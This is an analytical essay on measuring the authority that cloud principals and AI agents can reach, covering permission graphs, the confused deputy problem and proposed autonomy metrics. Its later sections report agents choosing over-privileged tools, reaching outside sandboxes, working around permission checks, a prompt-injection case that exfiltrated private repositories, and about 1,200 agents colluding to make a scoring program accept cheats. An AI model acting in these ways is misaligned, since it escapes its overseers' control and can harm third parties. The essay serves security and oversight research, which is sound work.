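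Shevrin and Margalit (2023), in *Detecting Multi-Step IAM Attacks in AWS Environments via Model Checking*, accepted false alarms. When their tool can't evaluate a condition, it assumes that a conditional grant applies and a conditional denial doesn't, as AWSHound does. Shevrin worked at Citi, the bank that provided the data and engineers for the main test.

The tool treats an AWS organisation as a system that moves between states. Each state records the organisation's policies and resources, and the credentials an intruder holds. Each AWS operation leads to a new state, and a model checker searches for a sequence of operations that ends with, for example, the intruder reading a secret file.

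This approach can find paths through roles that do not exist yet. In Shevrin and Margalit's example, one department's administrator cannot change its own permissions or read another department's files. But it can create a role with wider permissions, and that role can delete the policy protecting the files. A graph of existing roles would not include this path unless the tool had a special rule for this kind of permission, as AWSHound does.

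The bank's security engineers asked the tool 141 questions about roughly 100 accounts not yet in live use. A typical question was who could read or change certain stored files. The tool found at least one path for 99 of the questions and no path of up to ten steps for the other 42. Shevrin and Margalit judged every reported path correct and also ran the paths as scripts in a test environment. This is the best evidence that a tool can avoid false alarms on real policies, though it comes from the tool's own developers.

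One path resulted from a mistake that a human reader could easily miss. Somebody had apparently copied a policy from another account without changing all the account numbers. The policy contained a denial that seemed to protect the new account but had no effect there.

Not every correct path is a problem, however. About 60% of the paths had only one step, and some of these belonged to principals who were supposed to have the access. Shevrin and Margalit estimated that about half of all the findings needed fixing. They counted every path of two or more steps as a problem and added a share of the one-step paths, without asking engineers about each finding. The true figure could be lower, since companies set up many chains of roles on purpose.

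Published false-alarm rates can be hard to interpret. *Scalable Privilege Analysis for Multi-Cloud Big Data Platforms* (Sitharaman, Karim and colleagues, 2025) reports a rate of 6% in a simulation, but its definition does not make clear what the 6% is a percentage of. In an example from the paper, 12 of a simulated company's 250 users had escalation paths to its live systems. If the tool wrongly flagged 6% of the other 238 users, it would raise about 14 false alarms alongside at most 12 true ones. If instead 6% of its alarms were false, it would raise about one false alarm.

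### When analysts see only part of the configuration

Even a tool that reproduced AWS's rules perfectly could miss a real path if it could not read the policy granting a permission, or show a false path if it could not read a policy denying or limiting one. Bishop Fox pointed out that a tool can account for organisation-wide limits only if the person running it has permission to read them. Nguyen, Ho and To (2025) add in *SkyEye* that tools which use only one principal's credentials can miss paths that would appear if they combined what several principals can see.

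Hu and Khurshid measured how missing information affects the version of TAC that asks a company questions. They hid a random part of each generated case and simulated a customer who refused to answer some of the questions. TAC missed 57% of the paths with 10 questions and 27% with 100, about the same share as Cloudsplaining missed with the full configuration. When TAC chose questions at random instead of with its trained model, it missed more than 93% even with 100 questions.

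### Why one snapshot can mislead

A graph that accurately shows today's policies can still be a poor guide to who will have access tomorrow. In the Heat-ray study, for example, some arrows existed only because a person had logged in to a machine and left a credential there. Dunagan and colleagues considered the best case for the defenders, in which every machine destroyed the credential immediately after the login. Even then, an intruder who started from a typical machine and waited for people to log in could have taken over more than 700 machines within a day and more than 1,000 within four days.

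A graph of the logins at one moment would have shown few of these routes. Heat-ray's graph combined about a week of logins but ignored their order, so it could include an unusable path whose second step was possible only before the first.

Cloud permissions also change. In *Privilege Risk Evolution for Non-Human Identities*, Parisel (2026) studied one large organisation on Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, using about 100 snapshots taken over roughly a year. The study covered about 31,000 non-human identities, which are principals that represent programs and services instead of people.

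Parisel grouped identities that held the same roles at the same level of the organisation, and recorded every change from one set of roles to another. Sometimes these changes formed a cycle. For example, a program that can only read data today might have been an owner with full control last month, and be likely to become one again. A reviewer who looked only at today's snapshot would consider the program low-risk. Parisel proposed rating such a program by the most powerful set of roles in its cycle.

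In one family of related permission sets, 132 of about 1,200 identities repeatedly showed what Parisel calls a *ratchet*. This is a cycle in which at least one change has no direct reverse, so the identity can return to its earlier roles only through other roles. Parisel looked back over 21 periods of different lengths, and the clearest ratchets appeared in 18 of them. The periods all end on the same date, so each longer one includes the shorter ones, although Parisel describes them as independent. The result is therefore weaker evidence of a lasting pattern than 18 separate observations would be.

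These cycles record changes that administrators or automated systems made, not steps the identities took themselves, so they are not escalation paths. They still affect permission graphs in a similar way, because an identity's outgoing arrows change with its roles. Parisel acknowledged that the results come from a single organisation and that nobody has tested whether ratchets lead to security incidents. About 89% of the families contained only one set of permissions, so a single snapshot may be adequate for most of them.

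Companies can reduce the problem by analysing their policies more often, and computing time should rarely prevent this. TAC took at most 40 seconds on the larger of its two real cases. Shevrin and Margalit's tool took about six and a half minutes on a laptop to find a planted two-step path across 80 accounts.

Sitharaman and colleagues claimed a 100,000-fold speed improvement over analysis based on attributes, which are labels attached to users and resources. They calculated this figure from theoretical counts of operations for 1,000 users, about 1,000³ = 10⁹ for the older method and 1,000 × log₂ 1,000 ≈ 10⁴ for theirs. In their simulation with 4,000 users, the older method took 1.2 seconds and theirs took 0.12 seconds, a tenfold improvement.

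### Does reach separate risky principals from safe ones?

If almost every principal in an organisation can become an administrator, a reviewer learns very little about a particular agent by finding that it can too. Dunagan and colleagues found something close to this in the Heat-ray study. Of 1,000 randomly sampled machines that people had logged in to, 981 gave an intruder a way to reach more than 1,000 others. A reviewer who used this threshold to decide which machines to inspect would have ruled out only 19.

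The same threshold became much more informative when Dunagan and colleagues removed arrows from the graph and recalculated how far an intruder could spread. After one round of changes that Heat-ray proposed and they judged acceptable, 453 machines in a fresh sample of 1,000 exceeded the threshold. After ten rounds, only 41 did, few enough to examine individually. Reachability was therefore least useful for identifying risky machines in the original graph, which was the least secure, but that graph still showed which changes would help most.

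An exact count might distinguish between principals that all exceed a threshold. Dunagan and colleagues kept counts above 1,000 confidential, so readers can't tell how much those 981 machines differed. But if two principals can each reach the other, they can reach the same set of principals, so their counts will be equal. In an organisation with many such connections, many principals may have identical counts.

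The Heat-ray data are from 2007, and more recent studies do little to update them. Hu and Khurshid's cases can't show how common escalation paths are, because every case had one. The 12 users out of 250 in Sitharaman and colleagues' study belonged to a company the researchers had invented, so the proportion reflects the researchers' assumptions. Shevrin and Margalit used real policies but did not report what share of principals could reach each target. Their 42 unsuccessful searches do show that there were some resources that no principal could reach within ten steps. It may therefore be more informative to ask whether an agent can reach a particular database than whether it can reach a great deal.

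None of these studies tested whether principals with greater reach cause more harm. Dunagan and colleagues had no incidents to compare with their graph, because they knew of no large company whose internal network had suffered the kind of attack they modelled.

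## What changes when the holder of the permissions is an AI agent?

Developers designed most cloud security tools to find out what an intruder could do with a stolen account. An AI agent can cause trouble without an intruder, because it already has access and chooses its own actions. The text it reads can also change those choices. A permission graph can still show an agent as a point with arrows, but it is harder to decide which arrows to draw.

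### Whose permissions an agent uses

An agent can act with its user's permissions, its maker's, or its own. *Introducing Attack Path Management for Entra Agents in BloodHound Enterprise* (Shamir, 2026) describes how an agent can come to use its maker's permissions in Copilot Studio, Microsoft's product for building agents. The maker can store credentials in the agent, which then uses them to reach other systems for whoever is asking.

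Suppose Maya works in finance and builds an agent that answers questions about company documents. Tom, a new employee, is allowed to use it. Maya can read the salary records, but Tom can't.

| The agent acts with | Can Tom get salary data through it? |
|---|---|
| Tom's permissions | No |
| Maya's permissions | Yes, if the agent's tools can fetch the records |
| Its own permissions | Only if an administrator has given the agent access to the records |

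In the middle row, Tom's own permissions make no difference, and the system that stores the records receives what looks like a request from Maya. Tom has authority in Miller's sense without the permission. A colleague who can edit the agent has more authority than Tom, since they can change its instructions and tools while it keeps using Maya's credentials. If the agent accepts anonymous users, anyone with the link can do what Tom can. Shamir points out that if one team reviews the public link and another reviews the stored credentials, each may find nothing wrong.

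Acting with the user's permissions avoids this problem, but it can give an agent far more access than its task requires. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* gives the example of a coding assistant connected to GitHub, a site where programmers keep their code in collections called repositories. With one common kind of token, the assistant can use about 40 tools, 16 of which can make changes, in every repository the user can access. To summarise the open issues in one repository, it needs two read-only tools. A narrower token would be enough for that task, but it might not cover later tasks, such as repairing code or working in another repository.

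### Tools and other agents

Many tools run on someone else's server with their own credentials, which add to the agent's authority. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege* points out that the system issuing an agent's credentials can measure only the authority it has issued. If a tool's owner replaces its read-only credential with one that can also write, every agent that uses the tool may gain write access, even though nobody has changed the agents' permissions.

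The set of tools also changes quickly. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) cites a count of 177,436 agent tools that developers created between November 2024 and February 2026, all in public repositories for the Model Context Protocol, a standard way of connecting agents to tools. Some agents find and choose such tools while they work, so an administrator who draws the graph in advance can't know which ones to include.

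Agents also hand work to other agents. Surapani and colleagues say that in a well-designed system, authority only shrinks as it passes from the user to the main agent, then to its helpers and their tools. A reviewer could then be sure that the whole chain can do no more than the user. But this no longer holds if anything in the chain has its own credentials. In one of Shamir's examples, an agent starts an automated workflow, which starts a second workflow that uses its own stored connections. The decision to grant the second workflow access to something may not depend on the original user at all.

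### The confused deputy

A *confused deputy* is a program that uses its authority on behalf of someone who is not entitled to it. The program has permission for what it does, so checking its permissions doesn't reveal the misuse. Maya's agent becomes a confused deputy if it gives Tom the salary records.

An ordinary program can make this mistake only through the kinds of request its programmers wrote it to accept, but an agent can make it through almost anything it reads, because language models do not reliably separate instructions from the material they are working on. In *prompt injection*, somebody plants text that an agent will treat as an instruction. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege* mentions a reported case in which a malicious instruction in a public GitHub repository led an agent to read its user's private repositories and publish what it found, all of which the user's token permitted.

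Surapani and colleagues treat prompt injection as a failure of authorisation, in which an agent uses the user's authority to act on untrusted text. They recommend keeping a delegation graph, which records who holds authority and who passed it to them, and an information graph, which records where content came from and where it can go. An email inbox belongs in both, because an agent needs permission to read it and strangers can write to it. Before an agent acts, the system would check the delegation graph to see whether the authority exists, and the information graph to see whether the content that prompted the action should be allowed to trigger the use of that authority.

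The permission graphs that cloud tools draw resemble only the delegation graph. An analyst could add an arrow to the agent from everyone who can write something it reads, but for an agent that reads the web, that means nearly everyone. The resulting graph would be the same for a model that almost never obeys planted instructions as for one that usually does, so Miller's complaint about cautious bounds applies here too.

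### Allowed steps that add up to something else

A reviewer can read an ordinary program to learn which steps it will take and in what order. An agent chooses its steps as it goes, so it may combine permissions in a way nobody considered. Suppose an agent may read customer records and post on a public help forum. While trying to fix an error, it could post a question that includes a customer's details. Both actions are allowed, and neither alone would have exposed the customer. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) lists harm from combinations of authorised actions among the features that distinguish attacks on agents from attacks on simpler language models, but such harm can also occur without an attacker, as in the forum example.

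The GitHub assistant's 40 tools make 780 pairs and 9,880 groups of three, so nobody could review every combination. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege* instead labels each permission by whether it exposes the agent to untrusted input, gives it sensitive data, or lets it send information out or change things. No agent may combine all three in one session. This makes the review manageable, but it depends on correct labels. If someone overlooks that a tool can send data out, the rule will allow the combination it was meant to prevent.

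The labels also stay with the session after the agent gives up the permission, because the agent may remember what it read. That memory weakens the protection AWS gets from letting a principal use only one role at a time, because an agent could read a secret in one role, switch to another and publish it. A graph that follows only permissions would miss this, because the agent carries information between the roles, not permissions.

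### A graph that includes agents

In July 2026, SpecterOps extended BloodHound Enterprise to agents in Entra, Microsoft's cloud identity system. Shamir's description of the extension lists what the graph contains.

| Part of Microsoft's system | What the graph records |
|---|---|
| Agent identities | Who owns and controls them, and the templates, called blueprints, that they belong to |
| Copilot Studio agents | Their owners, who may use them, whether they act with their makers' credentials, and which connections and workflows they use |
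| Power Automate workflows | Which connections they use and which other workflows they can start |
| Azure AI Foundry, a service for building AI applications | Its projects, and who holds roles over a whole account |
| The existing Entra and Azure graph | Which existing account corresponds to each agent identity |

With these arrows, BloodHound can trace a path from Tom to the agent, then to Maya, then to the salary records. It can also show the effect of one compromised blueprint. An intruder who controls a blueprint may be able to act as every agent identity that belongs to it, and each identity may have different access.

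The extension draws the arrow from an agent to its maker only after confirming that the agent doesn't act with the user's permissions. It leaves out several relationships that it can't yet collect reliably, such as who shares a connection, and doesn't yet cover the agents inside Foundry. The graph is therefore closer to a lower bound on the routes that exist. SpecterOps made the opposite choice in AWSHound, which keeps a doubtful grant unless the tool can rule it out. If a company used both tools to compare an Azure agent with an AWS agent, some of the difference would come from how the tools treat uncertain arrows.

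Even a confirmed arrow can overstate what a user could do. If Maya's agent can search only one folder, Tom can't use her other permissions through it, but a path search that treats him as able to act as Maya would count them all. The list of relationships includes no arrows from people who write the documents an agent reads, so the graph would not show that a stranger could redirect the agent by writing one of those documents.

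### How often agents use more access than they need

*When Lower Privileges Suffice* (Yang, Bu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents choose powerful tools when ordinary ones would do. Each of its 544 scenarios had a task, three ordinary tools and three that had broader access or bypassed safeguards. In one scenario, an agent has to record that an employee has a new manager. It can use the normal personnel system, or write directly to the database and skip the usual checks. Two language models and then human reviewers confirmed that each tool could complete the task alone, so no agent needed a powerful one.

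The ordinary tools sometimes failed with a temporary error, such as a lost connection. Yang and colleagues counted a choice as over-privileged if the agent used a powerful tool before it had tried all the ordinary ones. Six of the eleven models did this in more than 30% of scenarios. The rate was 64.9% for Qwen3-8B, a small model that anyone can download, but below 10% for GPT-5.2, GLM-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

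Most of these choices seem to be reactions to failure. GPT-5.2 chose a powerful tool first in 5 scenarios, after trying one ordinary tool in 13, and after trying two in 35. Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues (2026), in *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?*, tested this by running the same scenarios without errors. Qwen3-8B's rate of choosing powerful tools fell from 56.6% to 8.1%, and a larger Qwen model's fell from 63.4% to 6.1%. The agents seem to seek access more to finish their tasks than out of a general tendency to seek power.

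Parkinson and colleagues also found that the original measure misses many unnecessary choices. Every ordinary tool worked on the second attempt, so an agent that had tried all three could still have retried one of them. The table gives their results for five of the eight models when each ordinary tool failed on first use.

| Model | Used a powerful tool before trying every ordinary one | Used a powerful tool at any point | Finished without a powerful tool |
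|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 56.6% | 70.4% | 6.4% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 38.4% | 77.2% | 18.8% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 18.0% | 87.3% | 5.5% |
| GPT-5.2 | 5.7% | 16.0% | 50.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.5% | 7.9% | 11.9% |

Kimi K2.5 used a powerful tool in nearly nine out of ten scenarios, although it seems fairly cautious in the first column. Claude Sonnet 4.6 rarely used one, mostly because it stopped after the errors and reported the problem, which left about 80% of the tasks unfinished.

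Telling the agents how powerful each tool was helped less than it first appeared to. For Qwen3.5-397B, it halved the rate in the first column, to 19.1%, but lowered the rate in the second only to 73.0%, because the model mostly tried more ordinary tools before turning to a powerful one. When Parkinson and colleagues also told the model to use the least powerful tool that would work and to retry after errors, the second rate fell to 39.3%, and the model finished 51.1% of tasks without a powerful tool.

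Training a model to refuse harmful requests did not reliably reduce how often it chose more privilege than a task needed. Yang and colleagues applied one such method to two small models. In one, harmful behaviour fell from 67.4% to 10.5% on a separate test, but over-privileged choices fell only from 68.8% to 62.5%. In the other, over-privileged choices rose from 50.4% to 60.7%. Training aimed at least privilege worked better, reducing Qwen3-8B's rate of over-privileged choices from 64.9% to 27.0%.

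The rates depend heavily on the set-up. Llama-3.1-8B scored 55.9% in the original study and 12.9% in the repeat, where it often responded to errors by calling tools that did not exist. All the tools were simulated, and by December 2026 developers had released much stronger models. The agents also had permission to use all six tools from the start. The results are therefore good evidence that agents use spare permissions, but they do not show how often agents would follow an escalation path to get new ones.

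### Tests and incidents beyond an agent's limits

A test called Siren comes closer to answering that question. Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, uses it to see what agents do when they could leave a *sandbox*, a sealed-off workspace in which they can use only certain files, programs and connections. Each agent receives a routine task in a deliberately weakened sandbox, and something outside would help it finish (O’Rahilly and Kaviani, 2026, *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren*). According to a Chinese news report, the instructions contain no request to leave and no authorisation to use anything outside (杨, 2026, *Anthropic 推出 Siren 蜜罐系统*).

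Faisal (2026) reported in *Anthropic's Siren Test Catches Claude Slipping Out of Its Sandbox* that recent Claude models reached outside their sandbox, or tried to, in 21% to 32% of scenarios. They misused what they found in only 0.6% to 1.6%. 杨 reported that the older Claude Mythos 5 misused what it found in 25.8%.

Anthropic had reported fewer sandbox escapes when it released Claude Mythos 5.2 earlier in November (Kovacs, 2026, *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes*). *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Help Net Security, November 2026) reports that Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside a weakened sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 3.3% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 39% for Mythos 5. These rates are higher than the misuse rates, probably because they include uses that the testers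 considered justified.

Mythos 5 and its successors all faced weakened sandboxes with something useful outside, but Mythos 5 used what it found about twelve times as often as the others. A graph that records only what an agent could reach would give them the same score. Behavior also depends on instructions. O'Rahilly and Kaviani found that simple measures, such as describing the sandbox and its rules to the agent, reduced how often models reached outside by up to 96%.

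Low rates in tests may not carry over to real work, because models sometimes realise that they are being tested. In a different set of Anthropic's tests, discussed by cheema (2026) in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, this awareness appeared to influence a substantive choice by Mythos 5.2 in 43% of transcripts and by Opus 5.5 in 36%. cheema complains that Anthropic did not report whether it made the models behave better or worse.

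Anthropic's monitoring of Mythos 5.1 in internal use found cases in which the model worked around faulty permission checks or started helper agents with the checks turned off. The model did this to complete the user's task. These cases made up less than 0.01% of monitored responses, a figure that excludes any cases the monitoring missed.

The rate was far higher when the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, asked Mythos 5 to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 attempts, the model went beyond the test and affected real people and organisations. The testers had deliberately given it internet access and turned off its usual safeguards. Because the task called for breaking into things, the result is weak evidence of how often an office assistant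 would do the same, but it shows that a model may go beyond its assignment.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four other cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems. The instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left the models connected. A permission graph based on what the evaluators believed would have omitted the internet connection, which was the most important one.

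In the largest known incident, in July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to work separately on a cybersecurity evaluation communicated through an unsanctioned message board, and about 700 took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The independent evaluator METR investigated, and noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident* reports that the agents' motive seems to have been to learn how the evaluation was scored. Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, adds that they worked together for days to make the scoring program accept cheats.

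A graph based on the agents' intended permissions would presumably have shown 1,200 points with no arrows between them. Someone who assessed each agent alone would have overlooked what they could do together.

### Routes that nobody has drawn

The main objection to graph-based measures is that they count only known kinds of arrow, and a capable agent may discover others. Developers can fix a tool that misreads known policies, but studying AWS's rules more closely would not reveal an undiscovered flaw in the software that enforces them.

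The best evidence for the objection is *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date*, which the UK AI Security Institute published in December 2026. Both OpenAI models compromised a hardened simulated network, unaided, in every completed run, although the institute had not deliberately planted a way in. The conditions favoured them, since nobody was actively defending the network, the models' safeguards were off, and a set-up error had given them extra access at the start. A permission graph might also have shown a route even though none was planted. But something similar has happened outside a simulation. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* notes that the OpenAI models in the Hugging Face incident left their test environment through a previously unknown flaw.

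A defender of graph measures can reply that a lower bound is still useful for comparing agents. Even if every agent can reach more permissions than the graph shows, the one with more known routes may still be able to reach the most. We can test this with the four principals from earlier, where A holds 2 permissions, B holds 4, C holds 3 and D holds 10. Suppose there is an unknown route from C to D.

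| Arrangement | Permissions A can use, according to the graph | Permissions A can really use |
|---|---|---|
| A can act as B, and B can act as C | 9 | 19 |
| A can act as B only | 6 | 6 |
| A can act as C only | 5 | 15 |

The reply works for the first two arrangements. The second is the first with one arrow removed, so A can reach everything in the first that it can reach in the second. Adding the same unknown routes to both can't reverse their order, but it could make them equal. If the unknown route ran from B to C instead, A could use 9 permissions in either arrangement, so removing the known arrow wouldn't reduce the number.

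The reply fails for the last two arrangements. Acting as C is much more dangerous than acting as B because C is next to the unknown route, but the graph shows C as slightly safer. A lower bound is therefore more reliable for judging whether a cut helps than for comparing two agents. Even for a cut, it is reliable only if the unknown routes stay the same, and they might not if the administrator has to install new software to make the cut.

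The institute's networks offer a rough practical check. A model first compromised the small, weakly defended one in April 2026. GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that came before the two Astra models, never compromised the hardened one. The institute did not rank the networks by counting arrows, and they differ in size, but the one that looked safer resisted attack for longer. That advantage had largely disappeared with the two Astra models, and GPT-6.2 Astra compromised the hardened network at a median cost of $168.

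## What measures of reachable authority have been proposed for AI agents?

Between June and October 2026, researchers proposed at least seven numerical measures of an AI agent's authority. Most improve on a plain count of permissions by giving dangerous permissions more weight than harmless ones. Few also cover what an agent could do through other principals. Parisel's *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* goes furthest in covering this. It measures how widely an agent's permissions range across an organisation, and includes the permissions of other agents it could influence.

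### Distances between permissions

Parisel represents an organisation as a tree. In the paper's example, the whole company is at level 0, its divisions are at level 1, departments at level 2, teams at level 3 and individual resources, such as a report or a signing key, at level 4. To find the distance between two permissions, an analyst looks for the smallest unit that contains both resources and notes its level, D:

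distance = sensitivity multiplier ÷ 2²ᴰ⁺¹

If only the company as a whole contains both resources, D is 0 and the divisor is 2. Each level further down multiplies the divisor by four, so two permissions within one team are very close together.

The sensitivity multiplier ranges from 1 to 2. It rises with the need for secrecy and protection against tampering, and it is higher where an agent gets access itself than where it only approves access for others. A resource inherits the labels of every unit above it, and a pair of permissions takes the higher of its two multipliers. Sensitivity can at most double a distance, while one level of the tree changes it fourfold, so position in the tree always affects distance more than sensitivity does. For example, two of the most sensitive resources in the same department are at most 2/32 = 0.0625 apart, while two harmless ones in neighbouring departments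 are 1/8 = 0.125 apart.

The imaginary company has two divisions, Operations and Corporate. Operations contains Finance, Engineering and Compliance, and Corporate contains Legal. Most of the resources have a multiplier of 1.75, which gives these distances:

| Where the two resources are | Smallest unit that contains both | Calculation | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same Finance team | The team | 1.75 ÷ 128 | 0.0137 |
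| Different Finance teams | Finance | 1.75 ÷ 32 | 0.0547 |
| Finance and Engineering | Operations | 1.75 ÷ 8 | 0.21875 |
| Operations and Corporate | The whole company | 1.75 ÷ 2 | 0.875 |

An agent's score is the greatest distance between any two of its permissions. This suits a company that worries about agents with access across departments, but it ignores what an agent can do within one department. Two permissions on the same resource have a distance of zero, so an agent that may read and delete the payroll database scores no higher than one that may only read it. An agent with a single permission also scores zero, even if that permission is to send wire transfers. Parisel acknowledges that the distance ignores the type of operation and leaves this to future work.

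### What an agent can reach through other agents

The scores also depend on an *influence graph*, in which an arrow from one agent to another means that the first might affect what the second does. An arrow requires two things:

1. **Contact.** Either the first agent can write to something that the second can read, or the two can send each other messages.
2. **Enough influence.** If they share a resource, the influence is the greatest distance between anything the first can write and anything the second can read. If they exchange messages, it is the greatest distance between any permission of one and any permission of the other. It must equal or exceed a threshold that the organisation's security staff choose.

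A message link counts in both directions, because even if one agent only hands tasks to another, the reply may contain text that changes what the first agent does.

An agent's *effective autonomy* consists of its own permissions and those of every agent it can reach along the arrows. If the arrows among principals A, B, C and D stood for influence, A's effective autonomy would contain nine permissions, the same nine A could use by acting as B and C. Parisel describes this as a worst-case screen, which does not show that one agent can command another or that information has ever passed between them. Like Miller's bound, it is conservative because it ignores behaviour.

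A system satisfies *least autonomy* if it meets three conditions. First, no agent's effective autonomy may contain two permissions further apart than a fixed limit. Second, somebody must have authorised every arrow. Third, agents must not be able to collude, which mainly means that an agent that can approve another's access must not be able to influence that agent or be influenced by it.

In the example, the threshold is 0.21875 and the budget is 0.5. Every arrow is authorised, so only the budget and the collusion test can cause a failure. Two of the ten agents are single, and the other eight form four pairs.

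| Agents | Relevant permissions | Result |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | Writes audit evidence in Compliance and reads legal records in Corporate | Exceeds the budget, at 0.875 |
| A pair | One writes to Finance and Corporate, and to a queue that the other reads; the other also reads build records in Engineering | The writer exceeds the budget, at 0.875; the reader passes |
| A pair | One writes interest rates in Finance, and to a queue that the other reads; the other also reads a signing key in Engineering | Both pass, at 0.21875 |
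| A pair | One can approve the other's access to a release file and can also influence it | Both are within the budget, but they fail the collusion test |
| A pair | One can influence the agent that decides whether to approve its access | Both are within the budget, but they fail the collusion test |
| One agent | Reads a compliance bulletin | Passes |

The system fails because two agents exceed the budget and two pairs could collude. Both agents exceed the budget through permissions they hold themselves. Influence raises three other agents' scores fourfold, from 0.0547 to 0.21875, but none comes near 0.5. The example therefore doesn't show an agent exceeding its budget only because of what it could reach through others, the case a list of current permissions would miss. The two collusion failures do depend on reachability.

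The threshold can also exclude a dangerous route. Suppose one agent writes to a queue in Finance, and a second agent reads only that queue but can replace a signing key in Engineering. The influence formula compares what the first agent writes with what the second reads. Both are the same queue, so the influence is zero and there is no arrow. The first agent's effective autonomy therefore omits the signing key, even though that agent could plant an instruction in the queue that leads the second agent to replace the key. The screen does not always give a worst case for agents that meet through a shared resource.

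The measure also does not trace escalation paths like those Principal Mapper finds, because all the measure's arrows run between agents. If an agent is allowed to assume a cloud role, it counts the role's permissions only if someone has already added them to the agent's list.

### A price for the authority an agent holds

*Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* proposes charging agents for extra permissions by the minute. Each agent has three limits:

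- The *baseline* is what it holds all the time, at no cost.
- The *envelope* is the most it can hold unless its owner changes the policy.
- The *ceiling* is a set of combinations that it may never hold, whatever it is willing to pay.

An agent can borrow permissions beyond its baseline, up to a limit called the envelope, by drawing on a budget that refills steadily. Each minute, borrowing uses up an amount of the budget equal to the total weight of the borrowed permissions times a multiplier. The suggested weights are 1 for reading a resource, 3 for writing to it and 9 for administering it, which means changing its settings or who may use it.

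The multiplier rises with the number of these properties a session has: untrusted input, sensitive data, and a means of sending information out or changing things. With one property, it is 1/(1 − 1/3) = 1.5. With two, it is 1/(1 − 2/3) = 3. The system refuses any request that would add the third. The multiplier applies to every permission the agent has borrowed, so adding a risky one also increases the weight of the earlier ones.

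The paper illustrates this with a coding assistant that has to repair a failing build in a public repository. The assistant's baseline already includes reading public comments, which counts as untrusted input. The charge for reading the code is 1 × 1.5 = 1.5 units a minute. Writing to the repository would add a way to send information out, so the charge for reading and writing together is (1 + 3) × 3 = 12 units a minute. The assistant reads for six minutes to find the fault, then also borrows write access for six minutes, and returns both permissions. With a small surcharge for its repeated request, the total charge is 93 units. Borrowing both permissions for 20 minutes at the outset would have brought the charge to 240 units.

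In a later task, a planted instruction tells the assistant to collect its user's private code and publish it. The assistant borrows read access to one private repository after another, and each request raises the price of later ones, from 3.5 to 49.3 units a minute. Its budget can't cover a ninth repository, and about ten minutes later the budget runs out and it loses access to the other eight, having held each for between 11 and 18 minutes. The ceiling blocks the attempt to publish much earlier, because publishing would combine all three risky properties. The price only limits how much private code the assistant can see and for how long.

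If the system works as intended, an agent with the paper's budget of 600 units and a refill of 5 a minute can use at most 600 + 5 × 60 = 900 units in an hour, unless its owner approves more. But this doesn't limit the harm the agent can do in that time, since it may need only seconds to disclose a secret.

Elastic least privilege prices the authority an agent holds, whereas effective autonomy covers the authority it could reach. In Parisel's example, the agent that writes interest rates can influence, through a shared queue, an agent that reads a signing key, so its effective autonomy includes reading the key. Elastic least privilege would charge the first agent the same for writing to the queue regardless of who reads it. However, its price falls as soon as an agent gives a permission back, while effective autonomy does not account for time.

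*Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* defines an agent's authority as everything it can cause, directly or through a credential or tool within its reach. However, the paper's system can charge only for permissions it has issued, so its guarantees assume that it controls every route by which the agent can act. The paper calls this its most demanding assumption. Helpers that an agent starts share its budget, so the agent can't avoid charges by delegating to them, but the paper leaves longer chains of delegation as an open problem.

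*CreepScope* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) also measures authority over time. It counts one unit for each unnecessary permission within an agent's reach at each step of a task. Suppose a task has three steps, and each needs a different permission. If the agent holds all three throughout, it has two unnecessary permissions at every step, for a total of 6. If it receives each permission when needed and keeps it, the total is 0 + 1 + 2 = 3. If it receives each permission when needed and loses it after use, the total is 0. Across 12 invented workflows, the three arrangements averaged 26, 13 and 0.

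Yu and colleagues distinguish the permissions an agent has been given from those it could reach through delegation, but their simulation contains no delegation, so the two are always equal. Like the elastic scheme, *CreepScope* defines reachable permissions but measures only those the agent has been given.

### Weights for the tools an agent can see

Iyer and Babu (2026), in *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive*, calculate an agent's weighted exposure at each step by adding the weights of all the tools it can see. A tool that only reads has a weight of 0. A tool that makes a reversible change, such as moving a file, has a weight of 1. A tool that takes an action that is irreversible or visible to outsiders, such as sending an email or transferring money, has a weight of 4.

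Iyer and Babu chose a weight of 4 for irreversible actions so that one would count for more than two reversible actions, although 3 would have been enough. The choice affects the exposure figure, but they say the exact value matters little because their method's adjustable risk penalty can compensate for a different weight. With every tool visible, their test agent had 23 tools with a weight of 4 and 3 with a weight of 1, for a total of 95. Lowering the higher weight to 3 would reduce the total to 72.

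They used the measure to compare ways of choosing which tools to show an agent. Their own method first searches for a short route to the goal that avoids risky tools where possible. It then hides any risky tool until a trusted step has confirmed that the agent should use it. For instance, an agent replying to an email can't see the tool for sending mail until the system has confirmed the recipient.

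The main experiment had 182 tasks and about 100 simulated tools. Iyer and Babu used a simple program instead of a language model. The program always obeys a planted instruction if it can see the tool the instruction calls for. They tested each method against 240 such instructions.

| Tools the agent can see | Average number of risky tools | Average weighted exposure | Planted instructions that succeeded |
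|---|---|---|---|
| All tools | 26.00 | 95.00 | 100% |
| The ten that best match the request's keywords | 2.66 | 7.77 | 100% |
| Those it could use at that point | 1.51 | 4.74 | 75% |
| Those on the shortest route to the goal | 0.20 | 0.45 | 25% |
| Iyer and Babu's method | 0.18 | 0.34 | 0% |

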